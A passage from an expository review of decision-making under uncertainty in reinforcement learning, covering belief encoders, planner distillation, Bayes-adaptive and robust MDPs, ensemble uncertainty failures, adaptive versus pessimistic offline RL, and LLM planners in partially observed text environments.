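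The belief is a set of unordered, weighted particles, but an ordinary policy network needs a fixed-length list of numbers, so an encoder converts the particles into such a list. The simplest encoder that Gupta and colleagues test keeps only the mean and covariance of the particles. Others use higher moments, or features based on log Σ *w* exp(*t* · *x*), where *x* is a particle, *w* its weight and *t* a chosen probe point. Two learned encoders, Deep Sets and PointNet, process each particle separately and then pool the results. The Set Transformer also compares particles with one another before pooling.

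Gupta and colleagues trained the encoders either from reward alone or in two stages. In two-stage training, the encoder first learned to reconstruct the particles or to predict a task-specific answer, and the policy then learned from the encoder's output. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are for encoders that stayed fixed while the policy learned.

| Task | Mean and covariance | Set Transformer, reward only | Set Transformer, reconstruction first | Set Transformer, task answer first |
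|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag: find and tag a moving target | 55 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag: the same with a shorter view | 32 | 43 | 40 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag: search the right dens | 29 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| Odd–Even: name a hidden whole number | 31 | 22 | 62 | 87 |
| Beacon Sweep: reach all five survivors (share reached) | 22 | 21 | 87 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon: reach the one who signals least | 13 | 12 | 13 | 88 |
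| Diffuse Beacon: reach the one with the noisiest signals | 13 | 11 | 13 | 91 |

On an eighth task, Car–Flag, the agent has to visit an information point to learn which end of a track holds the reward. The task has only three possible beliefs, and all three learned set encoders solved it from reward alone.

The three beacon tasks show most clearly that a faithful encoding can still be a poor input for control. Training the Set Transformer to reconstruct the particles made it encode where the survivors were, which was nearly enough for Beacon Sweep. But on Faint Beacon the agent succeeded only 13% of the time, while going to a survivor at random would succeed 20% of the time. Faint Beacon requires comparing the groups of particles, which the policy did not learn to do from reward alone.

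The jump to 88% is less impressive than it looks, because the encoder had learned to predict the correct survivor's position, which almost gives the policy the answer. Training on such labels can also hurt performance. On Lantern Ant Tag, Deep Sets scored 59% from reward alone but 30% after learning to predict the target's position. Gupta and colleagues explain that a single predicted position discards the uncertainty the agent needs when deciding where to search. Most-likely-state planning has the same flaw. The lost uncertainty may not fully explain the drop, since learning to reconstruct the particles also lowered the score, to 38%.

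In Hideout Ant Tag, the two possible layouts have the same mean and covariance by design, so the simplest encoder cannot distinguish them. Most agents with other encoders score between 70% and 77%. The target is in the nearer den 74% of the time, so these agents may be searching only that den.

The study cannot show whether an explicit belief is better than a learned memory, because it includes no recurrent policy. Its only history-based baseline stacks recent observations, and only eight of them in the Ant Tag tasks. In the beacon tasks, the encoders receive the complete long-run distribution of signals from the first step, while the baseline starts with nothing. This distribution is not a Bayesian belief about where the survivors are. Gupta and colleagues also used only one learning algorithm, and only one pretrained encoder for each combination of encoder type, task and training target.

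### Copying a planner that keeps a belief

A designer can also use an explicit belief to train a policy that does not keep one. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion Planners*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) run a belief-based planner in a simulator and train a recurrent network to imitate it from raw images.

The Scavenger test takes place in a random floorplan of three to six rooms with a circle, a square and a triangle on the floor. A hint, hidden in one of several marked places, identifies the correct shape. The agent must find the hint, go to that shape and make a guess. It fails if it touches a wall, guesses before it has the hint or chooses the wrong shape. The hint is a picture in one version of the test and a sentence in the other.

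The planner tracks the possible locations of the hint with a particle filter. It assumes that the hint is in the most likely place, plans a route there and replans if the hint isn't there. As in Brafman and Shani's planner, this optimism is safe because the agent must know the answer before it commits itself. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every plan checks places with at least a fraction δ of the initial probability, the planner needs at most 1/δ + 1 replans, rounded up. In Scavenger, δ is one sixth, so the planner needs at most seven replans. The proof assumes that the hint doesn't move, the sensors are perfect and no move makes part of the search impossible later.

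The training differs from the usual imitation method in two ways. First, the loss gives extra weight to the steps where the planner switches tasks, by adding the average error over those steps to the average error over all steps. Without this extra weight, a network that always continues its current task could score well, since in a run with 100 steps and four switches it would be right 96% of the time. Second, the training data includes the network's own run if the network completes it by itself in at most about 1.1 times as many steps as the planner, and the planner's run otherwise.

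The resulting policy succeeded more than 90% of the time in both versions. Two agents trained with the standard PPO algorithm never exceeded 5%, even though they had at least 50% more simulator steps and a reward that guided them first towards the hint and then towards the correct shape. One of them found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it. Because the baselines shared the imitator's image encoders and much of its architecture, the training signal probably explains most of the difference. The baselines did not include Wang and colleagues' method or recurrent state-space models, so the result does not show that learned memories in general need a planner to copy.

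The policy also handled some unfamiliar situations. It followed deliberately vague hints, such as a description of the triangle as a capital A without its crossbar, more than 60% of the time. With 8, 12 and 18 rooms, it succeeded in 80%, 50% and 36% of runs, so the abstract's claim of over 75% on larger floorplans holds only for 8 rooms. Each of these figures comes from 50 runs, and each method was trained only once.

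Fang and colleagues' criterion puts the planner in the second family and its imitator in the first, although the imitator usually behaves as the planner would. The imitator lacks the planner's guarantees, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time still breaks a rule or runs out of time in some of the remaining attempts. Scavenger also requires only a simple kind of belief. The agent has to remember where it has searched and what the hint was, but its observations are never wrong, so it never has to decide how many times to look before trusting what it sees.

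## What do ensembles and robust planning add when the model itself is uncertain?

The number of looks the two-door agent should take before acting on them depends on how accurate each look is. The belief-based agent was given this accuracy, but in practice someone has to estimate it. An agent that plans for 85% accuracy when the true figure is 65% loses reward without detecting the error. To account for uncertainty about the model, the agent can extend its belief to cover possible models as well as hidden states, or it can plan for the worst model in a given set. When nobody can specify the candidates by hand, ensembles can provide candidate models or policies suited to them.

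### A belief over models

A planner can treat the unknown parts of a model as hidden states that never change. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), control theorists worked on this idea in the 1960s under the name "dual control". The best-known version in reinforcement learning is the Bayes-adaptive MDP from *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002).

Its states, called hyperstates, are pairs (*s*, φ). Here *s* is the ordinary state, which the agent can see, and φ is a table that counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. The agent estimates the probability of reaching *s′* by dividing the count for *s′* by the total for that state and action. After each move it adds 1 to the matching count. The Bellman equation becomes

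*V*(*s*, φ) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*φ(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*, φ′) ],

where *P*φ is the estimate from the counts and φ′ is the table after the new count. The designer chooses the starting counts, which express what the agent assumes before it has any experience.

Exploration has value in this equation because *V* depends on φ′, the agent's knowledge after the move. Suppose that, of the two slot machines that a pessimistic agent handled badly, the familiar one pays 1 on 60% of plays. The agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for the other machine, so it estimates 50%. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing the familiar machine forever is worth 6. The agent could instead try the other machine once, stay if it pays and go back if it doesn't. A success raises the estimate to two thirds, so that branch is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 7. The failure branch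 is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is 6.2, so the agent should try the unfamiliar machine even though it expects less from the next play.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which makes the first race slower. A Bayes-optimal agent generally gets less reward than one that knew the model from the start, because it has to give up some reward to gain information.

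The difficulty is the number of hyperstates. In a problem with five states, each step can multiply the number of reachable hyperstates by five, or by nearly ten million over ten steps. Duff used simulation and simplified policies to avoid listing them all, and reports gains over simple heuristics. Another method, which the survey attributes to Strens (2000), needs less computation. It draws one model at random from the belief, solves it, and acts as though it were true until the next draw. But an agent using this method never acts purely to gain information. In the two-door problem, any model it draws has the prize behind one particular door, so it opens that door immediately and loses 5 on average.

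Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) extend the Bayes-adaptive approach to POMDPs, so that the agent learns the model, tracks the hidden state and plans at the same time. In the two-door example, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that its looks are 85% or 55% accurate. If the first look indicates the left door, the agent's belief in that door rises to 0.70. It learns nothing about the accuracy, because a good sensor and a poor one were equally likely to indicate the left door.

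The second look gives information about both the doors and the sensor. If it agrees with the first, the belief in the left door rises to 0.82 and the probability of a good sensor rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If it disagrees, the doors are back at 50–50, but the probability of a good sensor falls to 0.34. When the agent knew the sensor's accuracy, two contradictory looks returned it to its starting belief, but now they also give it a reason to stop looking. The best policy is to look twice, open the door if both looks agree, and otherwise wait forever.

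### Why a fully visible task can be partially observable

An agent may see the entire state and still not know what its actions will do. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that shows exactly where they are. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would work better.

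The map shows everything the robot needs, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense, but the training data are consistent with several ways of reading a new map. Ghosh and colleagues represent these as a belief over MDPs. Each test episode takes place in one MDP *M*, drawn from that belief at the start and fixed until the end. The full state is the pair (*M*, *s*), but the agent sees only *s*, so they call the problem an epistemic POMDP. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward in a new situation equals its expected reward in this POMDP, so solving the POMDP gives the best possible generalisation.

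Ghosh and colleagues use mathematics close to Duff's, but they judge the agent on a single test episode. The agent therefore has less time to benefit from exploring than one that keeps learning.

In their first experiment, the agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is correct. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again, for up to 20 steps. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and found that when its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step.

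Suppose that an agent gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rules out the rest. If those probabilities are right, its strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most probable label | 8.0 |
| Pick one of the three at random each time | 2.0 |
| Pick at random, weighted by the square root of each probability | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.5 |

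The last strategy is the best overall, and the square-root rule is the best for an agent without memory. Once the agent was sure of every label in the training pictures, all four strategies would earn the same reward on them, so training reward does not favor the better ones.

Ghosh and colleagues also show why finding the best policy for each possible world may not help. In one of their examples, two worlds are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first world and −2 in the second, another earns the reverse, and staying put earns 0. Staying put is the best memoryless policy, although it is not the best action in either world. An agent that could remember its first reward would do better by trying one risky action and switching if it lost 2, which earns a total of 8.5 on average with a discount factor of 0.9.

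### Training linked policies

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It does not build explicit models of the possible worlds, but uses random samples of the training levels in their place:

1. Draw several samples of the training levels, with replacement, so that each sample repeats some levels and omits others.
2. Start one policy for each sample and let it collect experience only on its own levels.
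3. Form a combined policy. For each action, take the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.
4. Update each policy with PPO to earn more reward on its own levels, with a penalty of α times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combined policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and use the combined policy in new levels.

If three policies would certainly go left and a fourth would certainly go right, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A simple average would go left 75% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues prefer the first rule because it keeps any action that at least one policy gives a high probability, and it also did better in their tests. When all the policies agree on one action, the combined policy takes it.

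Fang and colleagues cite this paper for the ensembles in their second family, but LEEP keeps no belief while it acts. The combined policy is memoryless and reflects uncertainty only in how random its actions are, so at best it could follow the square-root rule in the guessing game.

The main test used Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from the full range. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the average test scores after 25 million steps:

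| Game | PPO | PPO with a recurrent encoder | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

LEEP scored about 30% more than PPO on Maze and Heist. The BigFish difference is small compared with the variation between PPO's runs. The original paper also claims a significant gain on Dodgeball. These figures show a tie there, possibly because they come from a different point in training.

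For comparison, the recurrent encoder gave PPO a memory. The encoder learned to identify the training level more than 99% of the time, but PPO's scores on new levels did not improve. The memory did not help because nothing was hidden during training, so the policy had no reason to learn how to act when unsure.

Larger ensembles did better on Maze, where one, two, four and eight policies scored 5.11, 5.85, 6.53 and 6.91. Without the penalty that links the policies, an ensemble of four still beat PPO on Maze, with 5.78, but scored only 1.57 on BigFish and 0.65 on Dodgeball, well below PPO. Rahme describes the results as roughly consistent for α between 0.1 and 10, which seems generous because the Dodgeball score ranged from 0.78 to 1.69 within those limits. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not. These experiments are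 from 2021 and cover four games, so they show that the approach can work but are weak evidence of how it compares with current methods.

### Planning for the worst model

Robust planning requires no probabilities over models. The designer specifies an uncertainty set *U* of possible transition functions, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over policies π of [ min over models *P* in *U* of the expected discounted reward of π under *P* ].

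*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the more complete theory of how to compute this. They give each state and action its own set *U*(*s*, *a*), which leads to a robust Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *U*(*s*, *a*) of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s′*) *V*(*s′*) ].

Applying this equation repeatedly converges to a unique solution. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, as cited in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this takes only modestly more computation than planning with a known model.

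Separate sets for each state and action make the computation easy but can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a drone knows the wind will blow steadily all day, either from the east or from the west. With separate sets, the worst case is a wind that changes direction from square to square so that it always blows against the drone. The drone plans for this even though it knows the wind won't change.

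*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a common kind of set that contains every model within a distance ε of the best estimate. A larger ε protects against larger errors but usually lowers the reward the agent can guarantee.

In the two-door problem, suppose the designer estimates that looks are 85% accurate but wants a plan that still works at 70%. After two looks that agree, the belief for planning is then 0.845 instead of 0.970, and opening the door is worth 5.34 instead of 9.09. The agent should still open it, because looking again is worth only 4.18. So it follows the same rule as before, opening a door once it has a lead of two. The same calculation for other sets gives:

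| Lowest accuracy in the set | Best worst-case plan | Guaranteed average | Average if looks are 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Open at a lead of two | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| 80% | Open at a lead of two | 3.56 | 4.52 |
| 70% | Open at a lead of two | 0.93 | 4.52 |
| 65% | Wait | 0 | 0 |

The plan changes abruptly at an assumed sensor accuracy of about 67%. Above that, robust planning changes the return the agent can guarantee but leaves its actions the same. Below it, the agent never opens a door and loses the 4.52 it could have earned with a good sensor. The designer's choice between assuming 65% and 70% therefore matters more than anything the planner computes, and it can't be settled mathematically.

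*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts with a fixed policy and a minimum acceptable reward, and calculates how far the observation probabilities can change before the policy's reward drops below that minimum. For the lead-of-two rule and a minimum of 0, accuracy can fall from 85% to about 67%. A designer may find it easier to judge whether a sensor could be that inaccurate than to choose a set in advance.

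The robust approach differs most from the Bayesian one when the worst case is bad but not certain. Return to the sensor that is equally likely to be 85% or 55% accurate:

| Plan | Average at 85% | Average at 55% | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of two | 4.52 | −4.56 | −0.02 |
| Look twice, open only if the looks agree | 3.59 | −2.73 | 0.43 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian agent chooses the second plan and the robust agent waits. An agent that planned for the average accuracy of 70% would choose the first plan and expect to earn 0.93, but it would actually lose slightly. Besides knowing the average, the agent has to recognise when its looks are unreliable.

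The robust agent would wait even if the good sensor had a probability of 99%, since it ignores probabilities. That is a poor choice if the designer trusts the 99%, but makes more sense when nobody has a good basis for the probabilities. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent combines the two approaches by using probabilities to choose a set of models and then planning for the worst one.

Hidden states make robust planning harder, because the agent no longer has a single belief. The same two observations give a belief of 0.970 under one model and 0.845 under another. Several methods avoid this difficulty by searching directly for a finite-state controller, which works like the plan graph for the tiger problem. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) does this for problems where each transition probability lies within an interval. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain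 POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) reports solving such problems with hundreds of thousands of states.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses a finite list of complete POMDPs instead. This avoids the drone's problem, since the wind stays the same within each model on the list. The list can become very long when many details vary, so the method includes a way to find the model on which a policy does worst without checking every one. A policy that does well on one model may do badly on the others, like an agent that learns only its training levels.

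### When all the models agree and are wrong

All of these methods need at least one candidate model that is close to the truth. The candidates often come from an ensemble, and researchers often treat disagreement among its members as a measure of ignorance, as in MOPO's reward penalty. They reason that members trained on the same data should agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this on recurrent state-space models, which Dreamer uses to predict future states. In four simulated tasks, an agent swung up a pole on a cart or controlled a running cheetah, a hopper or a walker. For each task, they trained agents five times for a million steps, with both a continuous and a categorical version of the model. They also trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and measured uncertainty by how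 much the five predictions disagreed.

For each trained model, the researchers picked the ten starting points with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each one, the model predicted 50 steps ahead without receiving any new images. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones. A separate decoder, trained along with the model, computed the predicted positions from the latent state.

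The error grew as the imagined run went on, from both familiar and unfamiliar starting points. Disagreement stayed low from the familiar ones, and from the unfamiliar ones it started high but quickly fell to the same level. The models consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. When real images corrected the model at every step, the reward predictions were accurate and the errors from unfamiliar starting points shrank.

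Berger and colleagues explain this by an "attractor" effect, in which imagined runs drift towards situations that were common in training. For instance, the cheetah might actually be stumbling while the model has drifted back to predicting a normal run. The five networks were trained on many normal runs, so they justifiably agree about how one continues, but the cheetah is no longer running normally. A reward penalty based on disagreement would then shrink just as the prediction went wrong, and the agent could learn to prefer actions that work only in the model's predictions.

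The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for growing errors. It comes from two-dimensional plots of selected runs, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative. They contrast these runs with those of a model that works directly on body positions and becomes visibly unstable in unfamiliar situations, but that comparison uses a different version of the cheetah task. They present the main results as curves, without a single number for the size of the effect. Some of the fall in disagreement may come from how they chose the starting points, since the ten most extreme values out of many would probably be followed by less extreme ones. This selection cannot explain why errors grew from the familiar starting points while disagreement stayed low.

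They suspect that the cause lies in how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it. There is also a more general reason why disagreement can fail. For any group of numerical predictions,

average squared error = (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble measures only the variance of their predictions. If five models predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 and the truth is 14, the variance is 0.02 but the average squared error is 16.02. Almost all of the error is common to the five models, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal it.

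Models that share an architecture and training data are likely to share errors of this kind. Suppose five models estimate the accuracy of the two-door agent's looks from random samples of the same 1,000 looks, all recorded in daylight. Their estimates will typically be within a percentage point or two of 85%. If the agent then works at night, when its looks are 65% accurate, all five estimates will be about 20 points too high but no further apart than before. Training more models on the same recordings would not help. If a robust planner based its uncertainty set on these estimates, the set would exclude the true accuracy, so the planner's guarantee would not apply.

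The five networks in *Biased Dreams* also shared an encoder, which produced the latent states they learned from. If the encoder gave two different body positions the same latent state, none of the five could tell them apart. Using different architectures, encoders and data makes common errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

The two-door agent could discover its mistake by continuing to look. Two looks contradict each other about 26% of the time if each is 85% accurate, and about 46% of the time if each is 65% accurate. A few dozen looks would usually show the difference, but only to an agent whose initial belief gives the lower accuracy some probability.

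## Which family does better when both are tried on the same tasks?

Neither family does better on every task. On the standard tests of offline reinforcement learning, the best pessimistic methods still score higher on average than agents that keep a belief over several possible environments and adapt as they act. Adaptive agents do relatively well when the recorded behaviour is poor or varied and a wrong guess does little harm. Many comparisons change several things at once, so they rarely show how much of the difference comes from the belief itself.

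### Fixed policies against adaptive ones

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent trained on a fixed dataset should be able to change its behaviour while it acts, even if it sees the full state. It shares two authors with the 2021 paper about the zookeeper robot and linked policies.

One of their examples is an agent that learns to drive across a city from recorded trips. Most trips follow main roads, but a few use side streets that seem faster. A pessimistic agent stays on the main roads because it has little data on the rest. An adaptive agent can try a side street and turn back if it meets something unexpected. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes, a clear side street takes 10, and a blockage becomes visible after 3. Turning back at that point makes the whole trip 26 minutes, so trying the side street is faster on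 average if it is clear more than 37.5% of the time.

The other example is a room with four doors, three of them locked. The agent sees a picture of an object, and the type of object indicates which door is unlocked. Nothing is hidden, but the agent may misread a picture it has not seen before. If it does, and its policy depends only on the picture and its position, it keeps pushing at the same locked door until time runs out, because the picture and position stay the same. An adaptive agent tries another door when the first doesn't open.

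Pessimism can make this worse. Ghosh and colleagues tested a policy that scores each action by the average of several value networks minus a multiple of their spread. It did worse than a single network and tended to stop before it had tried any door. To see why, suppose one network values going right at 10 and going up at 0, and another reverses these values. Each move has an average of 5 and a spread of 5, so it scores 0 if the agent subtracts the full spread. If both networks value standing still at 3, standing still scores 3, and the agent stays where it is, like the freezing robot, even though nothing in the room is dangerous.

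Ghosh and colleagues prove that a fixed policy can perform arbitrarily worse than an adaptive one. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a line, *n* steps from either end. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and each step gives a reward of −1. The adaptive agent walks to one end and, if the exit isn't there, walks back to the other. It takes *n* steps half the time and 3*n* the other half, an average of 2*n*.

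An agent that chooses its direction only from its current position can't do this, because it doesn't know whether it has already visited an end. If it always goes right, it never finds an exit on the left, so it has to move at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that even the best such policy needs at least *n*²/2 steps on average. For *n* = 10, that is at least 50 steps, while the adaptive agent takes 20. An agent that tosses a coin at every step and turns round at the wrong end takes 300.

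The proof makes a strong case for memory, but a weaker one for keeping a belief. The adaptive agent only has to remember whether it has reached the first end. A cautious agent with that much memory would do equally well, since no step on the line is risky.

### An ensemble that changes its mind

The method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, APE-V (Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value Functions), does keep a belief. Unlike the linked policies of 2021, it updates that belief during an episode:

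1. Train several value networks on the same data. Each stands for one version of the environment that fits the data.
2. Give the policy an extra input, a list of weights that records how far the agent trusts each network. The weights start equal.
3. For each recorded step used in training, draw a random set of weights and work out how that step would change them. Update the value networks to take the change into account, and train the policy to pick the action with the highest weighted value.
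4. In use, update the weights after every real step, and let the policy act on the new ones.

An exact belief update would multiply each weight by the probability of the step in that version of the environment. APE-V has no model to supply this probability, so it replaces it with exp(−δ²). To get δ, it adds the reward that followed the action to the network's discounted value for the next state, then takes the difference between this sum and the value the network gave the action. If two networks start with equal weights, and δ is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, the first network's weight drops from 50% to about 2%.

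In the locked-doors task, APE-V had a higher success rate than both the pessimistic policy and a policy that averaged the networks. It often succeeded even when only one of its five networks read the picture correctly. It also learned to try nearby doors before more likely ones, which saved walking. When the researchers trained the networks without adaptation and applied the weight update only during use, the agent still improved a lot, but less than with the full method.

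The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In procedurally generated mazes, APE-V agents trained on 200 mazes solved 31% of new ones, and pessimistic agents solved 23%. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the reported variation between runs. On five datasets of simulated robots, APE-V averaged 81.1 and the best pessimistic method in the comparison averaged 80.0. Ghosh and colleagues call the robot gains relatively minor and suggest that the data rarely leave several clearly different strategies open.

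In the robot experiment, APE-V trained its value networks with the same pessimistic method it was compared against, so the experiment measured what adaptation adds to pessimism rather than comparing the two.

### Dropping the penalty altogether

Removing the pessimism penalty makes the test cleaner. Ni and colleagues showed that a large penalty keeps an agent on a familiar slot machine forever, but they also trained an agent on the same data without the penalty. This agent tries the unfamiliar machine for a while and then settles on the better one. Suppose it has 100 plays and spends the first 10 on the unfamiliar machine. It earns 100 if that machine always pays and 45 if it never does, compared with the 50 it could expect from playing only the familiar one.

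They also prove that datasets exist for which the best adaptive policy beats the best worst-case policy by a definite margin. The slot-machine data, which cover only one option, are one example. This happens because one very bad model can determine the worst case, however improbable that model is, whereas averaging over models limits its influence. The proof does not show that such datasets are common.

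The practical algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment. For each imagined run, it draws one model at random and uses it throughout. The policy has a recurrent memory and is not told which model was drawn, so it has to learn to infer this from what happens. The policy trains on both imagined and recorded experience.

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to control overestimated values. It does so with very long imagined runs. The estimated value of an action is

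*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γ^(*H*−1) *r*_H + γ^*H* × (estimated value after *H* steps).

The last term is the most likely to be too high, and discounting shrinks it as *H* grows. If that estimate is 20 too high and γ = 0.99, the error in the total is 19 after 5 steps but only 1.5 after 256. The imagined rewards must still be roughly right, so NEUBAY ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalises the networks' internal signals, which stops prediction errors from exploding.

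NEUBAY therefore still depends on disagreement, which *Biased Dreams* found unreliable in models that predict from images. NEUBAY's models predict the robot's measured state instead. On one running-robot dataset, Ni and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and error, where 1 means the two always rise together.

The table compares NEUBAY with the pessimistic method that had the best average on each group of datasets. For the last two groups, it uses the best pessimistic method that learns a model.

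| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, with narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as competitive with the leading conservative methods. This is a fair description of the results in the first row, but it somewhat overstates those in the last. NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

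NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 that combined medium-quality behaviour with moderate variety. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with medium-quality but narrow behaviour. On one of those 15, recorded from a moderately skilled hopper, it scored 54, while the best pessimistic method scored 111.

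These comparisons involve many differences in design besides pessimism. Ni and colleagues therefore also changed one feature of NEUBAY at a time. The penalties in this table are multiples of each model ensemble's disagreement, relative to its average on the dataset:

| Tasks | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 5 | No penalty and no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
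| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Heavy pessimism hurts this algorithm, while a light penalty makes almost no difference on the first group. A suitable penalty raises the hopper score from 54 to 106. But the researchers tuned the algorithm's other settings without a penalty, which puts the penalised versions at a disadvantage.

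The last column counts against the view that adaptation explains NEUBAY's results. An agent without memory can't use what it has seen to identify its environment, yet it does slightly better than one with memory on the NeoRL robots and only 4 points worse on the D4RL ones. Memory is essential only in the mazes, where NEUBAY scores far below its best rival. On the walking and running tasks, much of NEUBAY's performance probably comes from the large ensemble and the long imagined runs.

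All of these agents also had help that a real offline agent would lack. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. They leave choosing the settings from the data alone to future work.

### Where the debate stands

In their September 2026 position paper on adaptive priors, Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare an agent to learn from later experience. They want this training to produce a policy that has a memory, tries uncertain actions and can correct itself. Ni is also the lead author of NEUBAY, and the position paper cites NEUBAY's results, so it is not an independent assessment.

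The main technical argument for pessimism is that it prevents overestimated values, but Ni and colleagues reply that long imagined runs can also prevent them. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, and note that an agent can adjust the amount while in use. They therefore disagree with the conservative approach about how much pessimism to apply and when, which fits the small effect of the light penalty in the table.

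Another objection is that an offline policy only needs to be a stable starting point, since later training can teach the agent to adapt. Ni and colleagues consider this reasonable when the agent will get plenty of further experience, but not when it will get too little to recover the good actions that pessimistic training has almost ruled out.

They acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent improves through interaction, and that most direct evidence on adaptability comes from slot-machine-like problems or modified tasks. They propose letting an agent keep its memory over several episodes, in environments that may differ from the one in the data, and reporting its reward in each episode. Such a test could favour adaptive agents more than the usual scores do. Nobody yet has a theory of which datasets favour adaptive agents.

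### Language models that guess and language models that look

Language-model planners face a similar choice when part of a map is missing. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. A conservative planner plans only as far as its observed facts allow, often just into the next unexplored room, and then extends the plan. An aggressive planner guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

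The researchers tested both methods on 100 problems in each of two text environments. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In ALFWorld, it has to find a household object and put it somewhere else in a five-room house, without knowing the layout or where things are. Each method has two versions, one in which the language model writes the actions itself and one in which it writes a formal description of the problem and a classical planner finds the actions.

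For Coin Collector, some of the aggressive planners also received ten statistics about the maps, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 86% of the time. The table gives averages over the 100 problems and three language models, calculated from Huang and colleagues' results for different path lengths:

| Method | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
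| Writes actions, observed facts only | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Writes actions, guesses | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Writes actions, guesses with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Writes a formal description, observed facts only | 91% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Writes a formal description, guesses | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Writes a formal description, guesses with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Both strategies are about equally accurate. With the statistics, guessing uses about 40% fewer model calls but still leads to many more failed attempts. Without the statistics, it saves far fewer calls and fails even more often.

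On ALFWorld, the guesses had to come from the language models' general knowledge of homes. Among planners that wrote their own actions, the conservative ones again failed less often than the aggressive ones but used more calls. Among planners that used formal descriptions, the aggressive version used far fewer calls and also failed less often, so caution did not reliably prevent failures. Huang and colleagues think the many failures on ALFWorld probably happened because the environment is hard to describe formally.

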